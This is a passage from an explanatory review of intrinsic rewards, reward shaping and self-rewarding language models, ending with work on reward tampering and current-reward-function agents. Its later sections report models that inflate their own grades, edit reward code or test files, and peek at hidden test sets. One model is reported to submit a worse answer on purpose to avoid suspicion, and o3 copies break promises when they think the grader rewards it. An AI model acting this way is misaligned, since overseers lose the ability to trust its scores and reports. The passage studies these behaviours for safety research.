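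A designer can instead count visits over the agent's whole life, so that the reward for each state shrinks towards zero as the agent revisits it. The trivial maximum then depends on what counts as a state. A robot can reach 100,000 states by turning a five-digit mechanical counter, and a screen of static provides a new state at every step. Counting positions avoids the problem with static, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* reports that counts reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds. But many environments have too many states to count, and even in Bhaskara and Wang's grid, counting cells rather than pictures led to a worse world model than moving at random.

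### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action affects what happens next. It is the largest amount of information that the action can carry about the next state:

E(s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in state s. The first term is large when many different next states are possible. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that remains once we know the action.

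In Belikov's example, an agent at the centre of a grid can move up, down, left or right, and each action leads to a different cell. If it chooses all four equally often, the first term is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The outcome of each action is certain, so the second term is zero and empowerment is 2 bits. Suppose the grid is a plus sign made of five cells. At the end of an arm, one action leads back to the centre and the other three run into a wall, so only two outcomes are possible and empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A reward for empowerment draws the agent towards the centre, where it has more options.

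A television playing static adds no empowerment, because the picture is equally unpredictable whatever the agent does and the two terms cancel. But a dial that the agent can turn to any of 16 positions in one step provides log₂ 16 = 4 bits, twice as much as the centre of the grid. The trivial maximum is to stand at the dial and turn it at random forever, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy". An agent with a notebook could do the same by writing random symbols. Two agents could also keep each other's empowerment high by exchanging meaningless messages, provided each answered predictably.

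The one-step formula can also miss control that the agent has. In another of Belikov's examples, the agent makes two binary choices and then sees whether they differed. Neither choice alone gives any information about the outcome, so the one-step measure is zero, but together the two choices determine the outcome and carry 1 bit. Looking several steps ahead fixes this, though it also counts toys that take several steps to operate.

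Belikov compares these rewards with several others and concludes that camping affects every reward based on information and probably cannot be solved within the agent. Other rewards can offset particular failures, as a reward for covering new ground can draw an agent away from a dial. Belikov expects the environment to matter too, and proposes one where energy is too scarce for any agent to camp. Some of these rewards are also unreliable for exploring. Viteri and colleagues, whose work Metoyer surveys, constructed an environment in which maximising visit counts, prediction error, empowerment or information gain is an inefficient way to acquire information.

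### Choosing an internal reward by its effect on the task

None of these formulas refers to the task. Designers usually connect the two by adding the internal reward, multiplied by a weight c, to the task reward. They can lower c until the unwanted behaviour stops, but this may also remove the help with exploration that justified the internal reward.

A more principled approach is to treat the internal reward as something to optimise. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), distinguish the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness by which the designer judges its whole life. The optimal reward is the one that produces the fittest life on average:

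r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the full history of an agent that learns from r, in an environment drawn at random from a given set, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. In one experiment, the agent had to find food and water in a small grid and could eat only when it was not thirsty. Fitness counted only the time spent without hunger. The best reward function that a search found also rewarded the agent for not being thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. This helped because the agent was still learning, and the extra reward guided it towards a state in which it could eat.

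The optimal-reward criterion accounts for the learner's mistakes, because h includes the whole course of learning. The best reward found by the search is therefore at least as good, on average, as any other candidate for that learner in those environments. It may fail for a different learner, or in a building with a noisy television if none of the original environments had one. The search takes a lot of computation, since it has to run many lives for each candidate. And if fitness comes from a sensor that the agent can falsify, the search may select a reward that encourages it to do so.

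Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh replaced this search with a gradient method in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018). A network with adjustable numbers η produces the internal reward, and learning alternates between two steps:

1. Change the policy's numbers θ to raise the combined return from task reward and internal reward. Call the result θ′.
2. Change η in the direction that would have made θ′ earn a higher return from the task reward alone.

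The second step is possible because θ′ depends on η, so calculus can be used to find how a small change in the internal reward affects the updated policy's task return. If watching static on a screen lowers the task return, this step reduces the reward for watching it. The method improved on learning from task reward alone in most, but not all, of the games and simulated robots tested.

The method improves the internal reward only locally, by testing whether a small change to it would have helped the next version of the policy. This doesn't rule out a poor result later. The method also needs some task reward to learn from, which is missing in the situations where curiosity rewards are most useful. In a maze where the agent has never reached the goal, for example, the task return is zero for every small change, so the second step has no direction in which to change the internal reward.

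### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a different kind of guarantee. They identified extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged in any environment. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, which assigns a number to every state, and adds the discounted change in potential at each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

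**Theorem.** If Φ is bounded and γ is less than 1, a policy is best for the task reward plus F exactly when it is best for the task reward alone.

**Proof.** Start in any state s₀ and follow any policy. The extra return is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did. The extra reward therefore changes the return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount and leaves their order as it was. ∎

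The theorem shows how to remove the incentive to repeat a loop just to collect extra reward. In an early experiment, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle got extra reward for moving towards its goal, so it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward on each lap. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that do not come from a potential. The robot that rolled on and off its charging dock is another example. If the dock had a potential of 1 and everywhere else had 0, rolling on would earn γ = 0.99 and rolling off would earn −1, so the robot would lose 0.01 each round.

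A potential also removes the long-run benefit of falsifying a gauge. Let Φ be the battery reading b. A robot that falsifies the reading by clipping on a charged battery gets an immediate reward when the reading jumps, but its total extra return is still −b₀, the same as if it had left the gauge alone. The robot also has no reason to charge its battery, except to earn more task reward. A potential doesn't protect against a robot that edits the reward function itself. The theorem also doesn't repair the task reward, so if the best policy tampered with that reward before shaping, it will still do so afterward.

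*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a potential-based term may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

### Applying the theorem to curiosity

The theorem as it stands doesn't cover curiosity bonuses, because the potential Φ(s) depends only on the state, while a bonus for novelty or prediction error depends on everything the agent has seen. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an introduction to the field, notes that intrinsic rewards may therefore change the best policy.

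Forbes and colleagues' 2024 method pays the bonus as usual and takes it all back on the last step of the episode. If an episode has N steps and the bonuses are F₀, F₁ and so on, the last step brings

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

Dividing by powers of γ offsets the discounting of the later repayment, so the bonuses add up to exactly zero over the episode. The agent's actions cannot change this total, so the best policy stays the same. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions, so it covers visit counts and RND but not empowerment, which depends on what the agent could do next.

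Curiosity that brings no net reward can still help because the agent gets the bonus at once but learns about the repayment slowly, since the repayment comes at the end. Forbes and colleagues intend this delay. The bonus encourages exploration until the learner works out that it is worthless, and an agent that understood the scheme from the start would ignore it.

In DoorKey, the corrected bonus worked well with an adjustment that subtracts the average bonus at each step, so that the final repayment is not always a large loss. At α = 0.025, agents with the corrected bonus reached a stable solution after 1.26 million steps, compared with 6.07 million for the ordinary bonus. Without the adjustment, the agents never solved the puzzle, although the theorem still applied to them. At the smallest bonus tested, agents learned slightly faster with the ordinary bonus than with the corrected one. The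 researchers suggest that the agent learned to ignore the corrected bonus before solving the puzzle.

Long episodes make the method unusable. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 earned a thousand steps before the end requires a repayment of 1/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 23,000. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several such methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires a long series of moves before a player scores anything. It compared them with plain RND, which changes the best policy. In this game, RND makes agents seek out danger, a habit known as "dancing with skulls". Agents trained with the end-of-episode method never scored a point, because the size of the repayment quickly drove the policy to extremes from which it could not learn.

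Two other methods avoid the enormous deduction. The first subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay. It belongs to a family of corrections that extends *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). In Montezuma's Revenge, the best delay was a single step, and the agents still scored significantly less than with plain RND. The second method fades the bonus to zero during training. Scores rose well at first, then fell as the bonus neared zero at the halfway point and never recovered. This method guarantees the correct optimal policy only by removing the curiosity bonus, which these agents still needed.

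The 2025 paper's own method changes the curiosity bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions look good. The learner estimates future task reward and future bonus separately. If an action is worse than average for the task, the method lowers the bonus until the action also looks worse than average with curiosity included. If the action is at least average for the task, the method raises the bonus, where necessary, until the action looks no worse than average. Unlike in the earlier methods, the total bonus can depend on what the agent does, so an agent that fully understands the scheme can still have a reason to be curious when its choice doesn't affect the task.

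The proof assumes that the estimates are accurate and that the learner settles only on policies it could not improve by changing a single action. Early in training, the estimates are far from accurate. An agent that has never scored cannot yet judge which actions are better for the task, so the correction is little more than noise. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version that introduces the correction gradually. It scored significantly higher than plain RND over 20 runs each (p = 0.038), though only in this one game. All the methods they compared with plain RND are proven to leave the best policy unchanged, yet agents trained with these methods ranged from never scoring to outscoring plain RND.

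## Language models that supply their own reward

A language model trained without an answer key can produce its own reward. Developers often reward the model for being sure of what it writes, whereas curiosity rewards draw an agent towards things it cannot yet predict. Other developers have the model grade its own answers and use the grade as the reward.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and samples the next token from these probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy. It writes several answers to a question, each answer receives a reward, and the update makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. For mathematics problems, the reward usually comes from comparing the final result with a known correct answer. Having people supply these answers is expensive,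 and for the hardest problems there may be nobody who can. A reward based on the model's confidence in its own answer doesn't need people to supply correct answers.

### Confidence and agreement as rewards

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five such rewards. In the formulas, y is an answer of T tokens, yₜ is its token at position t, and πₜ is the model's probability distribution over tokens at that position.

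| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(πₜ) |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σ log πₜ(yₜ) |
| Probability | π₁(y₁) × π₂(y₂) × … |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ D(U ‖ πₜ) |
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer's final result is the most common among N answers, otherwise 0 |

H is again entropy, or unpredictability, here measured with natural logarithms rather than in bits. U is the distribution that gives every token the same probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If the vocabulary has only four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.25, the entropy reward for that position is −log 4, or −1.39, and self-certainty is 0. If the model instead gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy reward rises to −0.17 and self-certainty to 2.08.

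None of the formulas includes the correct answer. They rest on the assumption that answers the model is sure of, or keeps arriving at, are more often right. Trajectory-level entropy is also closely related to log p(o), the reward of the surprise-minimising agent in the dark room. But here the model writes the text whose probability it measures, so it can make that text arbitrarily predictable.

### Why the answers narrow

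Training often combines the expected reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model:

maximise E[r(y)] − β D(π ‖ π_ref)

The constant β sets the size of the penalty. If the reward stays fixed, the best policy has a known form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. With majority voting, the exponential is e^(1/β) for every answer that reaches the winning result and 1 for every other answer. If a share p of the model's answers reached that result before, the new share is

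p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers to 7 × 8 are 54, 35% are 56 and the rest are scattered, so 54 wins the vote. With β = 1, the share of 54 rises to 64% in the first round, then to 83% and 93% as the calculation is repeated. The share of the correct answer, 56, falls from 35% to 21% in the first round.

He and colleagues prove that if the winning result never changes and its share rises at every update, the model ends up giving that result every time. The proof describes the direction of training better than its speed. A share that rises at every update could in principle level off below 1, and the team's default training runs leave out the penalty on which the formula depends. They sketch a similar argument for the rewards based on confidence, in which the most likely answers get the highest rewards and so become even more likely. They call this process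 sharpening. Self-certainty doesn't fit the sketch exactly, because it measures how peaked the distribution is at each position and not how likely the chosen token was, but it also favours peaked distributions.

To observe sharpening, the researchers trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. On 22 of them, training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was correct and only made the model more confident in it. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

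### The rise and the fall

For the main comparison, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on problems from American school competitions. Training on the majority vote at first did at least as well as training on the correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

The five rewards failed in different ways, which one can largely predict from the formulas:

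- Self-certainty and majority voting declined gradually, and neither collapsed within one pass through the problems.
- Probability led to very short answers. Each further token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens earn 0.35 and a hundred earn about 0.00003.
- Both entropy rewards led to repetition. They are averages, so padding an answer with predictable text raises them. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 average −0.69 in log probability. If the model adds ninety repeated tokens at 0.99, the average rises to −0.08.

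Dividing by length would probably prevent the first collapse, but it makes the second possible. The team also tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of answers per question and the penalty. Performance still eventually declined under nearly every setting, and a run that combined the most stable choices collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, had found a similar rise and fall in several models. They trained the models on 7,500 problems, 128 at a time, and tested them every 20 updates on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of their three rewards.

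| Model | Reward | Before | Best during training | After 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 (update 20) | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Token-level entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 (update 20) | Collapsed |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 (update 20) | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Token-level entropy | 58.7 | 74.8 (update 40) | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 (update 20) | 52.2 |
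| Qwen3-4B | Token-level entropy | 59.1 | 79.8 (update 60) | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 67.0 (update 80) | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | Token-level entropy | 53.2 | 70.0 (update 60) | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 (update 20) | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Token-level entropy | 63.6 | 61.9 (update 20) | Collapsed |

With self-certainty as the reward, four of the five models ended with lower scores than they started with, and the exception had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. Token-level entropy did much better on the two Qwen3 models, which were still far above their starting scores after 80 updates. This reverses the ranking found by He and colleagues, in which self-certainty lasted longer than entropy. The two teams used different problems and different penalties, so neither ranking is a reliable guide to which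 reward will last longest in a new setting.

The early rise in Qwen2.5-3B's score came from better formatting, while its mathematics was already getting slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues counted the model's correct results separately from its correctly formatted ones. The test requires the result in a box, and the model failed to provide one on 67 problems before training but on only three after 20 updates. Over the same 20 updates, the number of correct results, boxed or not, fell from 291 to 289, and by update 40 it had fallen to 261.

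The researchers connect the decline to the loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", where a model often changes its approach. These words tend to come at points of high entropy, so a reward for low entropy discourages them. One of their examples is a polynomial division whose remainder is −13x + 3. Before this training, Qwen3-1.7B found the remainder but then expressed doubts about it until it ran out of space. After 40 updates on token-level entropy, it solved the problem and stopped. After 80, it added the terms incorrectly and answered −5x + 3 without checking.

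The two teams disagree about which models benefit. Zhang and colleagues think it depends on entropy before training. They blended a base model with its instruction-tuned version in various proportions, and the blends that started with high entropy improved while those with low entropy barely did. He and colleagues reply that high entropy can't be what protects a model, because in their runs base models started with more entropy than their fine-tuned counterparts and collapsed sooner. These findings can both be true, because a model with high entropy has more entropy to lose and so more to gain at the start, but how long the gains last depends on how often its confident answers are right.

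### Grading its own answers

Africa and Ting, whose self-grading models gave themselves nearly full marks for poor summaries, also state when an agent should be expected to do this. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are three conditions:

1. Some tampering action always brings a reward of 1, whatever the state of the world.
2. Any action that only does the task brings, on average, at most some amount r_task, which is less than 1.
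3. The tampering action is available in every state.

An agent that tampers at every step gets a return of 1/(1 − γ), the maximum possible. An agent that does the task for one step and then acts optimally gets at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering at every step therefore yields a return at least 1 − r_task higher.

The result holds for every discount factor below 1, including 0. Shortening the agent's horizon therefore does not help, because this kind of tampering yields reward immediately. It did help against a robot that had to spend many steps rigging its meter. The result depends heavily on the third condition. If tampering takes preparation, or is possible only sometimes, the comparison has to be made again.

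Self-grading satisfies all the conditions because the model can always give itself the highest grade. But the proof doesn't show whether the answer will be good, since the model can give that grade to a good answer as easily as to a bad one.

Africa and Ting tested this on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE. The runs differed in where the reward came from:

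- In the control runs, the model only answered, and its reward was the true score.
- In the "honest" runs, it answered and graded itself, but the reward was still the true score.
- In the self-graded runs, it answered and graded itself, and the grade was the reward.

The last two used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward. For summaries, the true score was ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Llama scored about 0.20 in the control runs and 0.05 when its own grade was the reward. In the latter case, its grades exceeded its true scores by about 0.92. In the honest runs, where the model gained nothing from inflating its grades, the gap was still about 0.55, more than half as large.

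Inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make tampering attractive sooner, because an honest attempt is less likely to earn much reward. Part of the difference may arise because a model that is right 80% of the time can't overrate itself by more than 0.2. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades too but still got 75% of the sums right, which fits the point that a model can give itself full marks and still do the task. These models are small, and the exploit was obvious because the prompt asked for a grade and the grade was the reward.

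### Tampering with reward code

A model working as a coding agent may be able to access the program that scores it. In 2024 Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, starting with one that rewarded flattery. They then gave the models a task in which they could edit the code that computed their reward. No earlier task had involved editing that code. A model that had been through the whole series rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%).

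In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies, including that experiment. They note that neither retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering. They also urge caution, because the experimenters designed the series of tasks to encourage gaming, and ordinary training may contain nothing like it. They rate the overall evidence for reward hacking, in which they include tampering, as "weakly plausible", based only on studies they had found by August 2025.

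*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects several later cases that did not need a specially built series of tasks. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn the contents of a secret test set. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

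The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, quotes OpenAI's account of another case, in which AI agents changed evaluation settings on the company's research computers in July 2026. Only this case resembles reward-function tampering, because reading a hidden test does not change the test or how it computes the score. But a model that looks for the grader has taken the first step towards changing it, and has shown that it is attending to the score.

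### Do trained models seek reward?

Cheating alone doesn't show whether a model has learned a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, or is working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues accept Turner's objection that training by reward need not produce an agent that pursues reward. They count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

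Such a model is hard to tell from a well-behaved one, because the two act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Asking the model, or telling it in the prompt what the grader likes, is unreliable, since a capable model may recognise the test. The team, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, changes the model's beliefs instead:

1. They pick a choice that hardly matters, such as whether a Python program builds a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension.
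2. They generate thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences.
3. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies ordinary coding tasks and count comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two rates:

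gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The two preferences must conflict because, in early trials with only one preference, models reasoned that users probably liked whatever the grader liked. A model trying to please users therefore looked the same as one seeking reward.

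The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Later copies sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. The gap changed little across copies when the conflict was between users and leadership, so it is unlikely that the later copies had merely become more responsive to documents in general.

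Another test used a choice that does matter. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. In the documents, honesty conflicted with completing the task.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
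| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy also broke its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents. So the documents about completion hardly changed its behaviour, and nearly all of the effect came from the copy becoming more honest once it believed honesty was rewarded. A developer who tested this copy in a setting where it expected honesty to be graded would have seen a trustworthy model. A task that required falsifying a report produced the same pattern.

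Højmark and colleagues also obtained two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks scored by automatic tests. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

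Anthropic found signs in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it earn reward.

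This is the best evidence so far against the view that reward only shapes a model and never becomes something the model aims at, but the trend over training comes from a single run of one model, on mostly short programming tasks. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to avoid being changed. And because the documents had to be reworked many times before models acted on them reliably, finding no gap in a new model would be only weak evidence that none exists.

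### What has kept such rewards useful

Stopping early preserves the gains from a confidence reward, but the reward keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall, so it can't show when to stop. The best stopping point also varies widely. Most of the models in Zhang and colleagues' table peaked within 60 updates, while He and colleagues' most stable run lasted about 1,000. In practice, a developer has to track the model's score on some problems with known answers.

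He and colleagues measure the collapse by recording the update at which the model's self-generated reward agrees with the true one less than 1% of the time. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers, and finding the collapse took less than a fifth of the computation of that training. As defined, the measurement requires known answers to the training problems because it compares the model's reward with the true reward, although the researchers say it needs no answer key.

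Training on few problems also helps prevent collapse. Majority voting stayed stable for all 600 updates with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The researchers think a model can become sure of a few answers without changing much else, and the model trained on 32 problems moved only about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512. Stability on small sets is useful when a model trains on the same problems it has to solve. On 40 competition problems without answers, the model improved and did not collapse.

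The model improved on other competition problems even after training on 32 problems for which nearly all of its majority answers were wrong. It can't have learned correct mathematics from those answers. It may have learned to finish and present its work, which would be consistent with Zhang and colleagues' count of boxed results, but He and colleagues did not test this.

A more lasting remedy is to base the reward on a check that is easier than the task. In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and a solution that is hard to find can be checked with a line of arithmetic. He and colleagues had models solve these puzzles and judge their own solutions, and accuracy rose well above what trajectory-level entropy achieved. Around update 200 the judgements became less accurate, which the researchers attributed to the model's attempts to exploit its own checking.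 The judgements then recovered, while the true score kept rising. An instruction-tuned model started above 60% and ended above 80%.

Self-grading ruined Llama's summaries but not this model, partly because arithmetic leaves less room for generous grading than a judgement of quality does. It also matters whether the update trains the grading step. Africa and Ting's update trained it along with the answer, so every generous grade made generous grades more likely. Leaving the grading step out of the update, or using a separate model to grade, prevents this direct reinforcement. The learner can still find answers that fool the grader, and Africa and Ting warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades anyway, for instance to influence whether its developer releases it.

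He and his colleagues favour graders that involve no language model, such as a compiler or a program that checks formal proofs, because these don't become less reliable as the learner improves. But the learner must not be able to tamper with them. Redwood's two models learned to rewrite automatic tests, which are graders of this kind.

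## Judging the future by the present reward function

A developer could lock the test files that Redwood's models learned to edit, but Everitt and colleagues do not expect locks or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable. They favour having the agent compare plans by scoring every imagined future with its current reward function. A plan to replace that function with one that gives higher scores then gets no credit for those scores.

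### Programs that rewrite themselves

The idea goes back to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function. The program runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a search for proofs. It makes a rewrite only after proving that doing so leads to higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The proof must use the current utility function, so the program can't adopt a bogus one merely because it would assign enormous rewards.

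This protects the utility function but not its input signal. Schmidhuber's standard example of utility is a sum of rewards that arrive as inputs. If an environment gives the most reward for repeatedly activating a pleasure centre, Schmidhuber accepts that the program may delete most of its own software, including the proof search, to activate it faster.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which ways of scoring the future protect a goal. Their results are easy to see with the cleaning robot whose reward is its battery reading, and which earns a return of 60 by working and recharging as it should. Suppose it could edit its reward function to return 1 whatever the reading. After the edit, it would have no reason to recharge, so assume the battery would soon be flat. Whether the robot makes the edit depends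 on how it scores the result:

- If it uses the reward function it will have after the edit, the edit is worth 100. The robot makes it.
- If it uses the present function, and assumes that it will go on acting as that function recommends, the edit changes nothing. Both futures are worth 60, and the robot is indifferent.
- If it uses the present function, and predicts how it would really behave after the edit, the edit is worth about 0. The robot leaves its function alone.

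Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a general version of each result. For the last kind of agent, they show that any change it makes to itself is harmless by its original utility function, because its later actions score as well as those of its initial policy. Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that such an agent won't modify itself, but he assumed that it changes itself only for a strict gain. The newer proof doesn't need this assumption.

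This approach requires the agent to know which of its actions would modify it, and how. It also protects only the utility function. In one of the paper's examples, a chess program finds that it can type a command that sets its own utility to 1 forever. An agent that judges by its present function would not type the command, since its later self would stop trying to win. But the theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard software to make it report wins that never happened.

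### The new objective

Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna later gave this principle the name current-reward-function optimisation and worked out what it assumes. Let Sₜ be the state at time t, and let θₜ stand for the numbers that define the reward function in force at that time. In an episode that ends at step m, a standard learner at time k tries to maximise

R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; θₘ)

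Each state counts for whatever the function in force at that moment says. Under current-reward optimisation the agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; θₖ)

Only the subscript of θ has changed. To see why it matters, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the agent's decisions and its rewards. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. For the standard learner, one such chain is

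action → next reward function → reward

The new objective removes this chain, because θₖ is already fixed when the agent acts at time k. A diagram can rule out a motive in this way, but it cannot confirm one, because the agent may have no reason to use a chain that does exist.

A longer chain can survive:

action → next reward function → next action → later state → reward

The agent uses a new θ at every step, so a change in the reward function changes what it does next. An agent might spend twenty steps pushing rocks into a goal area, then twenty pushing them out again. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and describe two ways for an agent to deal with it.

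A TI-considering agent plans for changes to its reward function. Working backwards from the last step, it calculates what it would do at each step under each reward function it might have by then. It then takes the action whose consequences score best by its present function. A TI-ignoring agent simulates complete plans as if it were certain to carry them out, scores them by its present function, and takes the first step of the best one. It then plans again with whatever function it has next.

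### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare their agents in a small grid with rocks, a diamond and a goal area. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and its reward at each step is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for θ_diamond and −1 for θ_rock. By mistake, the agent starts with a function that rewards rocks instead. Two floor tiles hold the values, and stepping on either tile flips its value between +1 and −1. Stepping on the user's tile sets both correctly. The designer relies on the agent to stay off the value tiles and not to walk around the user.

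Suppose there is only one rock and one diamond. The table gives the reward per step once the agent has finished moving things.

| Agent | What it does | Reward by the function in force | Reward by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | Flips θ_diamond to +1, then delivers the rock and the diamond | 2 | 0 |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the value tiles, then delivers the rock | 1 | −1 |
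| TI-ignoring | Walks past the user, then delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Learner of the intended reward | Goes straight to the user, then delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The standard learner tampers because setting both values to +1 earns it 2, while either honest setting earns only 1. The TI-considering agent doesn't change the values, but it scores lower than the tamperer on the intended reward function. It avoids the user because it predicts that meeting them would turn it into an agent that delivers diamonds, and its present reward function gives a diamond −1.

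The TI-ignoring agent does what the user wants, partly because of the layout. The user's tile is next to the agent's starting square, on the short way out. The agent calculates that stepping on the tile won't affect what it does afterwards, so it has no reason to make a detour. Once it is on the tile, its reward function changes and it plans for diamonds. If the user had stood in a far corner, the agent would have had no reason to go there and would have delivered the rock.

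The last agent treats the intended reward function as a fact it doesn't yet know, and goes to the user to find out.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report a small experiment with a related grid, where the agent can push around the words that state which object earns reward. The words initially named diamonds, but there were more rocks. A standard learner soon learned to push the words and collect rocks. The team's current-reward agent learned two separate predictions, one for the number of rocks in the goal area and one for diamonds, and acted on whichever matched the current rule. It left the words alone and collected diamonds much more successfully, although it would have switched to rocks if it had bumped into the words by accident.

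To work this way, an agent must be able to evaluate its present reward function on hypothetical states. The stream of rewards that a standard learner receives is not enough. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter think that most agents that plan with a model of the world could be converted fairly easily, and that agents without such a model would be harder to convert.

### The three assumptions

Everitt and colleagues show that a TI-considering agent has no motive concerning its reward function except to preserve it, and that a TI-ignoring agent has no motive concerning it. The first result requires the three assumptions about the reward function listed below, and the second requires only the first two.

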